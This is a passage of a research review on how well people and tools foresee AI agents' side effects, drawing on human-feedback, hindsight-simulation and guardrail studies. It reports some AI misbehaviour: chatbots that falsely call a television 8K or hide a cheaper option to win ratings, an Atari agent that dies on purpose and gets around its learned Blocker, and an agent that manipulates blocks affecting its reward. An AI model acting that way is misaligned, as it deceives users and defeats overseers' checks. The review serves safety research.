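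In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability when they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. This was true even when the outcome was false. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won their war against the British put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38%, compared with 21% among those who read no outcome. The British had in fact won, so the higher estimate can't have come from a better understanding of the war.

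The outcome students believed had happened also changed which details seemed important to them. On a seven-point scale, they rated the relevance of the detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.8 if they thought the British had won and 4.1 if they thought the Gurkhas had. Something similar probably happens after a robot soils a rug, when people come to think that any competent designer would have included surface type as a feature.

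Asking people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. Fischhoff told 80 other students to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, and the increase was still 9.2 points. A further 94 students had to guess the answers of students who didn't know the outcome, a task very close to judging whether anyone could have seen it coming. Those who had read an outcome guessed probabilities 8.7 points higher than those who hadn't.

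People also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. More of the events that people had called extremely unlikely or impossible took place than their estimates implied. When they later tried to recall their predictions, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had occurred. They also believed that almost none of the events they remembered calling unlikely had happened.

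Hindsight bias shifted estimates by about 11 points on average, which is enough that researchers shouldn't ask annotators after an accident whether they would have labelled the push as harmful. The bias could also have affected the torpedo experiment, because the panel knew which surprises had occurred and may have found those risks more plausible as a result. But a shift of that size won't make a bizarre accident look obvious, and some accidents are easy to foresee. Fischhoff also accepts that people can legitimately learn something from an outcome.

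### From fault trees to labels

Like the students with the pruned tree, annotators work from a description that somebody else wrote. The students at least had a line for "all other problems", but an annotator who can only approve or disapprove a push on vinyl has nowhere to record a suspicion that something is missing. Premortems are more like the earlier job of deciding which features the robot should record.

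The failures the students imagined, a car that didn't start or a plan that didn't work, also differ from side effects, which can happen when the agent does its task perfectly. If a premortem begins by telling people that the robot has failed, they will probably think of jammed wheels and lost boxes. It would be better to tell them that the robot delivered the box on time and the owner was furious. None of these experiments tried that. They also didn't give people the simulated consequences that some later experiments provide, or the step-by-step methods that engineering teams use in hazard analysis.

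The main limitation is that most of these experiments did not check people's answers against real events. In the fault-tree experiment, the 46.8% that students "should" have put under "other" came from the estimates of students who saw the full tree, not from breakdown records. Mechanics with the full tree blamed the battery for 41% of delays and students blamed it for 26%, so at least one group was well off the true figure. The experiment therefore measures whether people's estimates are consistent, and people can give consistent estimates for a list of causes that is badly wrong.

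In *Improving Planning*, a 2017 thesis, 52 Army cadets worked in teams on six field exercises, half using premortems and half using a standard military method to evaluate their plans. The teams then had to carry out the plans, which brought the experiment closer to real events. Researchers could test labels in much the same way. They could collect the labels before a robot enters a house, let it work there for a month, and count how many of its side effects the annotators had marked.

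## Experiments in which agents learn from human warnings

In experiments with learning agents, the agents receive warnings and then cause less harm. How much this reveals about people's foresight depends on whether the warnings came from a person or a program, whether that annotator already knew about the harm, whether the label came before the harm occurred, and whether the test included kinds of harm absent from the labelled cases.

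### From labels to a new plan

In 2020, Saisubramanian and colleagues introduced a method for learning about side effects, which they described at greater length in 2022. The robot collects feedback, fits a penalty function to it, and then plans its route again within the slack, which is the loss in task performance it is allowed.

The feedback can be approvals of single actions, corrections or demonstrations. After a correction, the robot treats every other action in that state as unacceptable, including ones the annotator never considered. In a demonstration, the annotator does the whole task, and the robot treats any part of its own plan that differs from the annotator's actions as causing a side effect. This produces false alarms, because someone who walks round the left side of a rug may not object to the right side.

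The researchers fit the penalty function with a random forest. To choose its settings, they train it three times, each time on two thirds of the labels, and check its predictions against the rest. This is a standard precaution against learning noise, but it can't reveal a harm that the annotator overlooked, because that harm is missing from the held-back labels too.

The last step is to plan again within the slack. To find the smallest slack that avoids all harm, the planner solves the task with all actions available, then without the harmful ones, and takes the difference in cost, which is four in the pale rug example. If no harmless route exists, this difference can't be calculated, so the researchers allow a 15% increase in cost instead.

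Saisubramanian and colleagues tested whether a robot could learn to avoid side effects from human feedback, using five box-pushing maps and five driving maps, each a 15-by-15 grid. In the driving task, a car that goes through a puddle at high speed splashes water, which carries a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby. Approvals from a strict annotator, who objects to every side effect, reduced the harm considerably after 500 questions. Corrections needed fewer samples. Demonstrations didn't always minimize the harm, even when the robot got more of them, because it learned nothing about places the demonstrator never went.

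Each of these annotators was the all-knowing oracle described earlier, so it could label a push before the robot made it. The positions of the rugs and puddles varied across maps, but the same things could go wrong. The two features that determine the box-pushing penalty have only six combinations, which 500 questions can easily cover.

One condition resembles having an annotator with limited foresight. A lenient annotator objected only to severe side effects, so the robot failed to learn about the mild ones. Neither the fitting nor the planning made up for the missing labels.

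### Choosing what to ask

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* builds on this method by having the robot choose its questions. The robot first assumes that every action is safe. It groups states with similar features and asks about at least one state from each group. After each round, it compares the answers with its earlier predictions and asks more questions in the groups where the predictions were worst.

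The measure of "worst" is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, Σ p · log(p/q), where p comes from the annotator's answers and q from the robot's previous model. When the annotator reports a severe side effect that the model had given a 10% chance, the divergence is log(1/0.1), or about 2.3. If the model had given it a 90% chance, the divergence is about 0.1. This method uses a well-informed annotator efficiently, but with an uninformed one it could make the robot overlook side effects. If the annotator and the model both rate pushing a box over hidden cables as safe, the divergence is close to zero and the robot asks most of its questions about other situations.

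The robot also chooses the form of each question. It can ask for an approval, a correction, a demonstration or a ranking of two actions, and in some versions the person also says how severe the side effect is. The robot chooses based on how informative each form has been, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to answer.

The researchers tested this method in a simulated city where robots damage grass, a room with vases, a box-pushing task with hazard zones, and the Atari game *Freeway*, in which a chicken crosses a road. It reduced side effects at least as well as the other ways of choosing questions, but it made the tasks slower. The average score for finishing, where lower is better, was 49.2 in the city, compared with 36.1 for a robot that ignored side effects, and 63.0 in the vase room, compared with 36.0. The researchers describe the effect on task performance as not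 substantial. That is hard to accept for the 75% increase in the vase room, though even a robot that knew all the penalties scored 54.5 there.

In the first three tasks, the annotator was again a program. When it had to name an action, it picked a safe one at random, favouring those that suited the task. It could therefore recommend a second-best action but never a harmful one. The method assumes that feedback is accurate and that the human knows the true pattern of side effects. The annotator also had little to overlook, since the features in the city and the vase room allow only three distinct kinds of state.

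*Freeway* is a partial exception, because the researchers used recordings of real people's play and eye movements. But the aim of the game is to avoid cars, so the players knew the harm before they started. The researchers plan user studies to check their assumptions.

*Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extended the slack method to side effects that several agents cause together. These agents also learned from models of human feedback.

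*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) includes an experiment with real participants that compared feedback the system requested with feedback people volunteered. People gave an average of 9.2 responses when asked and 5.2 when volunteering, with no clear increase in mental effort. But the volunteered feedback was a much better guide to how safe they felt, and the requested feedback was more uniformly positive. Feeling unsafe near a robot is different from foreseeing an accident, but the results suggest that people may answer a robot's questions positively without mentioning their worries. This is a reason to be careful about relying only on feedback the robot requests.

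### Finding an agent's blind spots

An agent can also learn when not to rely on its own choice of action. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) give the example of a self-driving car trained in a simulator without ambulances. On a real road it can't tell an ambulance from other traffic, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. They call a state a *blind spot* if the agent's chosen action would be unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same to the agent.

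Under this definition, one objection is enough to mark a state as a blind spot, but no number of approvals can rule one out. The agent therefore estimates how reliable its labels are, using a statistical method often applied to answers from many fallible annotators. It then trains a random forest to predict which other states are blind spots, and asks for help when it enters a predicted blind spot.

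This works only if the hidden cause tends to occur with something the agent can detect. Ambulances may differ from most cars in size or colour. If the cables under the vinyl mostly ran near wall sockets, a robot that could detect sockets might learn to ask for help there without a feature for cables. The approach is a good partial answer to the missing-feature problem, but someone must still object to a push near a socket.

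Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the idea on two simple games. In *Catcher*, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit, but some of the fruit on the right side of the screen is bad, and the agent can't tell which. In *FlappyBird*, the agent flies between pipes and has to fly low near copper ones, which it can't distinguish from steel ones. The annotator was a program that had learned the best way to play the real version of each game.

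They scored the predictions with F1, which combines completeness and discrimination into one number between 0 and 1. When a strict annotator labelled randomly chosen situations in *Catcher*, the agent scored 0.996 on states the feedback covered and 0.994 on other states. The researchers point out that a person wouldn't give feedback on random situations. With corrections from the same annotator, the scores fell to 0.478 and 0.461.

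Demonstrations did worst when the annotator was lenient and objected only to the most serious errors. A good player stays well away from bad fruit, so its demonstrations contain no labels for what to do near it. When the annotator then reviewed the actions on which the agent would have differed, and approved the tolerable ones, the scores were only 0.084 and 0.152. In *FlappyBird*, the agent averaged a reward of −373 with the same kind of feedback, compared with −316 if it never asked for help. After corrections, it averaged −125 while asking for help on 14% of its moves.

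Human experts may leave similar gaps. Someone who always lifts furniture over a rug might never show the robot what happens when you drag furniture across one, or think to mention it.

The high score on states without feedback is evidence that labels can generalize to new positions. But the harm in those positions came from the same bad fruit. The experiment didn't introduce a new kind of harm, such as a fruit that was safe to touch but damaged the paddle an hour later.

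### People who block actions in time

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), one of the oldest experiments, is the clearest exception to the use of programs as annotators. A person watched every frame while an agent learned to play an Atari game. The person blocked any catastrophic action before it took effect and substituted a safe one. After about four and a half hours, a neural network trained on these decisions, called the Blocker, took over.

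Two of the paper's authors watched the agents play, and the team had decided beforehand what would count as a catastrophe. In *Pong*, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen; in *Space Invaders*, it was shooting one's own defensive barriers; and in *Road Runner*, it was losing a life on the first level. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Agents with oversight caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders*, and their death rate in *Road Runner* fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

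People can label dangerous actions in advance and prevent even the first accident, at least when they know what to look for. Experiments with simulated annotators can't show this. But Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose catastrophes that a player can avert at the last moment, so the overseer only had to notice that the paddle was about to enter the forbidden zone. This required predicting a very short interval ahead, the condition under which drivers watching film of traffic also did best. The overseer didn't have to think of possible catastrophes.

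Another agent in the experiment received a large penalty after each catastrophe, but nobody blocked its actions. It never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In *Pong*, the researchers traced this to forgetting. After the agent had avoided the zone for a while, further training eroded what it had learned, and it had to enter the zone again to relearn it. Even for reversible harms, a retrospective label may not prevent repeats for long unless something keeps enforcing it.

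In *Road Runner*, the agent found a way to die that the Blocker had not learned to recognize. Dying at the right moment lets a player repeat the first level, where the agent could earn more points than on the second, so it learned to die on purpose. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it. A person would very likely have seen this death coming, so the main failure was that the Blocker did not generalize well enough from the labels. Some of the labels were also wrong, even though the people who made them had helped to define the catastrophe. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

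Watching for harm is also expensive when harm is rare. Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For *Pong* this is 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples, or about four and a half hours. The figure is low because a new agent attempts catastrophes often. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, it made about one attempt per 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days. A person who could describe the danger beforehand would save nearly all of this time, so foresight is more valuable for rare harms, which people have had the least practice with.

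According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), a later system called RLIF treats the start of a human takeover as a penalty in itself, so the person doesn't have to demonstrate a near-perfect alternative. Most systems of this kind still rely on an operator to watch and decide when to step in. *UniIntervene++* gives that decision to a second learning agent and keeps human takeover as a backstop. This saves labour, but the person still has to notice any danger that the second agent misses.

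### Teaching the robot what it lacks

A person may foresee a harm but be unable to tell the robot about it, because the robot has no feature that represents it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) developed the method mentioned earlier, in which a person teaches the robot a new feature by guiding its arm.

The process begins when someone pushes the arm off its path. If the features the robot already has can't explain the push, it concludes that one is missing and asks for several guided movements, called *feature traces*. Along each trace the feature should get steadily weaker, so every earlier position should score higher than every later one. For two positions s and s′, the robot models the chance that s has more of the feature φ as

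P(s > s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

and trains a neural network to fit these comparisons. This gets a lot out of a little teaching. A trace with 39 positions, the average in tests with an expert, contains 741 pairs, so ten traces give more than 7,000 comparisons.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds then tried the method on a simulated arm. Each gave ten traces for each of three features: height above the table, distance from a laptop and distance from a person. The features they taught were on average a little worse than an expert's, but far closer to the expert's than to random ones.

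This is good evidence that people can pass on a feature once they have it in mind. The participants didn't have to think of the laptop themselves, because the researchers had described each feature to them. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge, "we only tested whether users could teach features we tell them about". They note that in real use, a person correcting the robot would have to teach something they knew only implicitly.

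*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to a setting where people teach the robot all the features, one at a time, before it learns how to weigh them. This requires more foresight, because nothing has happened yet to remind people what matters. In the original version, seeing a cup move towards a laptop reminds the person that laptops matter.

In the coffee-cup experiment by Merker and colleagues, people taught the robot better when it named the feature in doubt, which shows that knowing about a harm isn't always enough to teach a robot to avoid it. The effects were small. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards, the robot's behaviour improved by 0.021 when it named the feature, and got worse by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after participants had watched it perform. The researchers also made sure that the robot always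 named the right feature, which it might not do outside the experiment. Still, they reminded participants of the task's aims before each condition, and people who had just heard that the laptop mattered didn't reliably teach the robot to avoid it. Annotators may therefore foresee more than their feedback conveys.

### What correct labels leave untested

| Experiment | Annotator | Knew the harm already? | Label before the harm? | New kinds of harm in the test? |
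|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saisubramanian and colleagues | Program | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* | Program, plus recorded players in one game | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues | Program | Yes | Yes | No, only new positions |
| Saunders and colleagues | Two of the authors | Yes, their team defined it | Yes | A new way to die in *Road Runner*, which the Blocker missed |
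| Bobu and colleagues | Twelve people | Yes, researchers described it | Yes | No |
| Merker and colleagues | Twelve people | Yes, researchers described it | Yes | No |

The third column has the same answer in every row. An agent avoids a harm this way only if the annotator labels it and the agent then learns from the label. If people labeled 40% of the side effects in a house and the agent learned to avoid 95% of those, it would avoid 38% of the total. An experiment with an all-knowing annotator measures the second figure but sets the first, which measures people's foresight, to 100%.

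Many of the harms in these experiments are so simple that real people would probably have labelled them correctly. Almost anyone asked whether a robot may push a dirty box over a pale rug would say no. But such a question doesn't test whether people would think of the harm themselves, which the researchers had already done by choosing the features.

Simulated annotators could still help researchers study foresight if they missed the same harms that people miss. Researchers could ask people to label a task whose side effects nobody has described to them, record which harms they leave out, and build a program that leaves out the same ones. The lenient annotator was a crude version of this, but a severity threshold set by the researchers determined which harms it left out, and real people may well overlook severe harms and object to trivial ones.

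## Experiments that show people simulated consequences

Before the robot moves, a simulator could show the robot's owner a short video of the box crossing the pale rug and leaving a streak of dirt, or a language model could describe the same outcome in a sentence. Annotators would then only have to recognize a side effect as unwanted, which should be easier than predicting it.

### Rating advice before and after the outcome

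Companies train chatbots partly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. But a shopper who rates a chatbot's advice straight after the conversation hasn't used the product yet, so the rating depends on a guess about how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that such early ratings reward chatbots for making people too optimistic. In their alternative, *Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation*, a model simulates what the user does with the advice and what happens next, and the rater sees this outcome before rating the advice.

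They define two values to explain the difference. Let s be the state of the world after the conversation, including facts such as whether a television has the resolution the shopper needs. Let z be the shopper's state of mind and θ their preferences. EU(s, z; θ) is the benefit the shopper can then expect, given the choices they will make. The *foresight value* averages this benefit over the states the shopper believes possible:

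foresight value = E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from the shopper's belief b(s | z)

The *hindsight value* averages it over the states that a *world model*, a model that predicts how the world behaves, treats as possible:

hindsight value = E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from the world model's estimate P(s | w)

Here w is the internal state of the world model. The conversation changes z, and so changes what the shopper believes, but it doesn't have to change w, because the designers can leave the conversation out of the world model's input. A false claim can therefore raise the foresight value directly, but it affects the hindsight value only through what the shopper does afterward.

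Liang and colleagues score each choice by its *true utility*. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that lacks the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Two sets have it, at $1,860 and $1,438, and a third, at $1,010, has no resolution listed. The $1,438 set scores 1 and the $1,860 set scores 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings described the cheapest set as 8K, and the simulated customer bought it. If such a claim makes a shopper 95% sure that the set has 8K, the foresight value of buying it is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. If the set lacks 8K, the true utility of buying it is −1.

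### Simulated judges and real shoppers

The experiments covered shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. Each task had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian food, and each conversation offered three options, each with a price and eight features. A feature could be present, absent or unspecified, which allows 3⁸ = 6,561 descriptions per category. The chatbot could see all the features, but the user had to ask about them.

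The feedback used in training came from a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than from real people. The model played the customer, simulated the outcome and judged which of two shops had given better service. For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons to train smaller chatbots. In the condition they call partial hindsight, the model received only limited facts about the outcome, such as whether the purchase met the customer's requirement.

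In the shopping task, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged 0.97 for customer satisfaction, on a scale from −1 to 1, but −0.71 for customers' true utility. With partial hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, which it did less accurately. In the restaurant and course tasks, training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility, while hindsight improved true utility.

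Real people then tested the finished chatbots, though only for shopping. Two hundred participants each got a written requirement, questioned one of the two chatbots and decided whether to buy. They then rated the service from 1 to 5. After buyers found out whether the item met the requirement, everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the item, and the researchers used returns to measure regret.

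| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome. This is good evidence that people can recognise a bad result they failed to predict, and that training on simulated results can improve a chatbot's advice.

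The evidence for using a language model as a simulated judge is weaker. In a separate study, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model every time. With only ten scenarios, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 26%, by the same calculation as for ten harmless pushes.

The study also covers only one way foresight fails. The shoppers relied on a chatbot that could distort their predictions, whereas a robot with a box doesn't persuade anyone that the rug will stay clean. Its owner may never think of the dirt, or may not know there are cables under the vinyl. Recognizing a bad purchase was also unusually easy, because the participants had their requirement in writing and only had to learn whether the purchase met it, whereas a side effect is usually something nobody put in the requirements.

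### Labels for imagined behaviour

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) applied a similar idea earlier, to agents that move around. Its method, ReQueST, first trains a model of how the environment responds to actions. The model then generates *trajectories* (sequences of states and actions) that the agent hasn't carried out. A user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, so before anyone deploys the agent, it learns what to avoid.

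The method chooses four kinds of trajectory. The first are those for which the predictions of several copies of the reward model (the agent's estimate of what the user wants) differ most. The second have the highest predicted reward, which can expose bad behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores as good. The third have the lowest predicted reward, to provide examples of danger. The fourth are as different as possible from anything already labelled. The designers can also set how realistic the trajectories must be. Less realistic ones can reveal more, but a person may not be able to make sense of them.

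In one test, an agent trained in one corner of a square had to start from the opposite corner, close to a trap it had almost never come near. ReQueST classified every unsafe position correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents that learned only from behaviour in the training environment failed 75% of the time. ReQueST therefore worked in a novel environment, but the "user" was a program with access to the trap's location.

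In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the idea with real people. An agent had to collect three apples in a simulated arena with a sheer drop at the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena while trying not to fall. The researchers used recordings of this exploration to train a model that generated video of imagined behaviour. Contractors then spent ten hours watching short clips and drawing a curve to show how well the agent was doing at each moment.

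The resulting agent collected two apples on average. A standard learning agent collected all three, but fell off at least 900 times while learning. Training with ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them mistakes by the contractors who explored the arena. A second version of the arena had blocks that affected the agent's reward signal. The standard agent learned to move the blocks instead of collecting apples, while the ReQueST agent could still do the task.

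The contractors had instructions to give negative scores near the edge or the blocks, so they recognised dangers the researchers had already described. Rahtz and colleagues note that the method depends to some extent on nearly unsafe states existing, but a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly. The researchers also assume that people can recognise unsafe states, and warn that future AI systems might tamper with their own mechanisms in ways people can't recognise.

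### Predicting what an agent will do to a computer

Agents that operate websites and office software can also cause delayed damage. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) gives the example of a database migration that causes harm one or two steps after the agent runs it. Many of these actions are hard to undo, which makes simulating them first attractive. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) describes a model that predicts how Word, Excel or PowerPoint will look after an action, so an agent can try an edit without touching the user's file.

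*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models predict the consequences of single actions. Trained annotators labelled 4,939 actions on 193 websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk. High-risk actions included deleting an account and posting a public review. Annotators who were unsure of an action's effect could carry it out and then revise the label, so some labels are based on observed effects. The frontier models of early 2025 caught less than 60% of the high-risk actions. Training a small model on the labels raised the share it caught from 20% to 76%. The trained model caught 90% of high-risk actions on new websites of a familiar kind, but only 67% on social and entertainment sites, which were left out of its training.

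The models also raised false alarms, though Zheng and colleagues don't report how often. Some models marked the intermediate steps of a passport application as high-risk, although nothing happens until the user presses "Submit". Others did the same with a "Checkout" button that only opened another page.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is a guardrail for harms that appear later. In the paper's example, an agent gets one project running by upgrading a computer's main copy of Python, but this breaks other software that depends on the old version. SafePred uses a language model to predict an action's immediate and later effects, then compares them with written safety rules. If it predicts a violation, it sends the agent back to try again.

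With this guardrail, compliance with the safety rules rose from 87% to 99% on one set of tasks and from 55% to 98% on another. On the tasks chosen for long-term risks, it rose from 93.2% to 100%. These last two percentages are consistent with a set of 44 tasks, which would mean the guardrail prevented three violations.

Chen and colleagues also had the system label single steps, taken from tests in which attackers had planted instructions on web pages. It labeled 90.6% of the steps correctly and raised false alarms on 4.5% of the safe ones, so an agent that takes fifty safe steps would set off about two false alarms. We can't calculate what share of harmful steps it caught from these two figures alone, because that also depends on how common harmful steps were. The system would have caught about 47% of them if they made up 10% of all steps, and 86% if they made up half.

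*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on office work and household tasks, with predictions unavailable, optional or compulsory. In office work, compulsory predictions raised all four agents' safety scores by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but used about six times as much text processing. Optional predictions lowered the scores of two agents and slightly raised those of the other two. In the household tasks, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose for one agent under compulsory predictions and fell for the other three.

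Zhao and colleagues also compared predictions with recordings of what agents did next. Several models caught a much smaller share of the risky steps when they had to predict further ahead, even though their overall accuracy stayed fairly steady. Accuracy can hide this problem because most steps are safe. If 95 of 100 steps are safe, a model that never warns is right 95% of the time.

They then reversed the predictions for one agent, so that risky actions looked safe and safe ones looked risky. Its safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1, but its task completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. The agent probably stayed safe largely because it could do so little, just as a robot would if its annotator disapproved of every push.

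Replacing ordinary predictions with real immediate outcomes, obtained by running each proposed action in a separate copy of the system, gave about the same safety score, 84.7. So better foresight of the next step was not enough to make this agent safer. But in these experiments the predictions were given to software, and a person might use them better.

### Harms suggested by language models

A language model can also help earlier, when someone has to decide which harms to look for. AHA! (2023), one of several tools described in *RiskLens* (2026), generates examples of how an AI system's failures could affect different groups of people. For the box-pushing robot, such a tool might list the owner's rug, the cat and the neighbour downstairs who can hear the box scraping. The annotator then judges these suggestions instead of having to think of them alone.

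Farsight (2024) works inside the software that developers use to build AI applications. It finds reports of past incidents that resemble the developer's project, and lets the developer explore and edit lists of possible uses, affected people and harms. A related tool, BLIP, collects unwanted consequences of digital technology from online articles. ExploreGen suggests possible uses and sorts them by the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) reviews the many checklists, cards and templates that serve the same purpose.

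Incident reports are particularly useful for harms that the annotator has never observed but someone else has. They are less useful for harms that no one has observed yet, such as a new wheel reacting with the dye in a rug. Tools that rely on news reports may also reproduce newspapers' bias towards dramatic harms.

Counting or rating suggested harms doesn't show how many of them will happen. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) examines the quality and categories of the harms that language models generate, drawing on harms reported in the news. This can show whether a list is sensible and varied. But if a model made fifty sensible suggestions for the robot's room, and only four of the fifty matched the room's five real hazards, discrimination would be 8% and the annotator would have to sort through 46 false leads.

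The website labels and the recordings of agents provide stronger evidence, because researchers can use them to compare predictions with what actions did. The same check is harder to run on suggestions about a whole product. Researchers could ask a model to list the harms of a product released in 2018 and compare the list with later incidents, but the model may have read about those incidents in training. A fair test needs a model whose training ended before the harms became known.

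A long list of harms may also make people stop looking for others. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024) warns that people may think less critically if they take a model's list as complete, much as the students did with the shortened fault tree.

### What the simulator leaves out

A simulator can only show what it represents, so if it leaves out the cables, the owner will see the box glide over the vinyl and approve.

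In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a simulated robot drives onto a hot plate, but an ordinary camera shows the burn only after the robot has left the plate. A safety controller that learned from ordinary camera images stops the robot on the plate, which keeps the burn out of view. With infrared images added, the controller drives the robot off before it overheats.

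The hindsight experiments had a similar failure. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight said the $950 model was the only suitable option, and the customer bought it. The simulated outcome would show that the racks were adjustable, but not that the customer could have paid $180 less, so the feedback would not discourage the chatbot from hiding the cheaper model.

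A simulation also has to stop somewhere, and Liang and colleagues derive a limit on how much their method can miss by stopping after N steps. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, later steps can account for at most γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two outcomes. With γ = 0.99, this is 36% after 100 steps and about 0.004% after 1,000. But the limit shrinks partly because the formula gives distant harm so little weight. If a floor is bare after a thousand pushes, a γ of 0.99 would make that damage almost irrelevant, even if the simulation showed it.

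A simulator's errors can also be systematic and harmful. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) points out that a world model can predict false outcomes in situations unlike its training data, which can cause a safety system built on it to miss even known kinds of failure. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a search for the best action can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. An annotator who sees only the plans that look best may therefore see a disproportionate share of the simulator's errors.

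The best reply to this is that the simulator and the annotator may have different gaps. ReQueST gives some support for this idea. Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall or other unsafe event and trained the simulator again. The agent was about as safe as before, because the simulator could still show the edge and the people watching knew it was dangerous without needing to see a fall.

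Suppose a house has 100 possible side effects, of which the annotator would foresee 60 alone and the simulator can show 50. Together they will miss only 20 if the side effects each misses are unrelated, but 40 if the simulator shows only what the annotator would have foreseen anyway. Language models learn largely from what people have written, so they probably miss some of the same side effects that people do, though they may also have learned what furniture movers know about cables and wool.

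These sums assume that watching the simulation never makes the annotator drop a correct worry. Zhao and colleagues found cases in which an agent took a prediction of zero risk as confirmation and went ahead without further checks. If people reacted the same way, a film of a box gliding over the floor could reassure an owner who had been worried about cables. If what the annotator misses is unrelated to what the simulator misses, 30 of the 100 side effects are ones that the annotator foresees but the simulator doesn't show. If the annotator dropped all 30, they would together catch only the 50 that the simulator shows, ten fewer than the annotator would have caught alone. It would therefore be sensible to have annotators write down their worries before they watch the simulation.

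## How engineers search for failures that have not happened

Engineers who design chemical plants, aircraft and medical devices also have to find hazards before the first accident. They follow written procedures that break the search into many small questions, rather than relying on whatever comes to mind. Turner (2019), in *Risk Assessing the Risk Identification Process*, finds that the most popular procedures have a lot in common. A small team with mixed expertise meets under a facilitator and goes through the design piece by piece, while a scribe records each hazard on a worksheet. The procedures differ mainly in what the team asks about each piece.

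### Failure mode and effects analysis

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), a team lists the functions of a product or the steps of a process, and the ways each could go wrong, called *failure modes*. The team then traces the effect of each failure mode and scores its severity from 1 to 10. It also scores how often the cause is likely to occur and how hard the failure would be to detect. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) describes this procedure and then applies it to AI.

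Suppose one of the box-pushing robot's steps is to stop at the far wall. Dust on its distance sensor could make it stop too late and dent the plaster with the box. The team might score this failure 4 for severity, 3 for occurrence and, because the owner would hear the thud, 2 for detectability. The *risk priority number* is the product of the three scores, here 4 × 3 × 2 = 24, and the team deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

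Multiplying these scores is unsound because they are *ordinal*: they put failures in order but don't measure the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but it needn't be twice as bad. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) gives an example in which two failures both get 192. One scores 3 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 8 for detectability, like a robot that often scuffs the skirting board. The other scores 8, 3 and 8, like a robot that occasionally breaks an heirloom. If the team raises both severities by one point, the total for the scuff rises to 256 and the total for the heirloom to only 216, so the scuff now looks more urgent. This happens because multiplication treats the step from 3 to 4 as an increase of a third and the step from 8 to 9 as an increase of an eighth, which nothing in the scale justifies.

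A bad ranking can make a team spend its money on the wrong hazards, but it doesn't remove any from the list. The team searches for hazards before ranking them, by asking how each step can go wrong. For a motor or a valve, experience and the manufacturer's instructions usually provide good answers. In *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, a review of methods for nuclear plant control systems, Teikari (2014) points out that software's failure modes are generally unknown, so software experts have to work them out. A robot's route planner is software, so its designers have the same difficulty.

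### Hazard and operability studies

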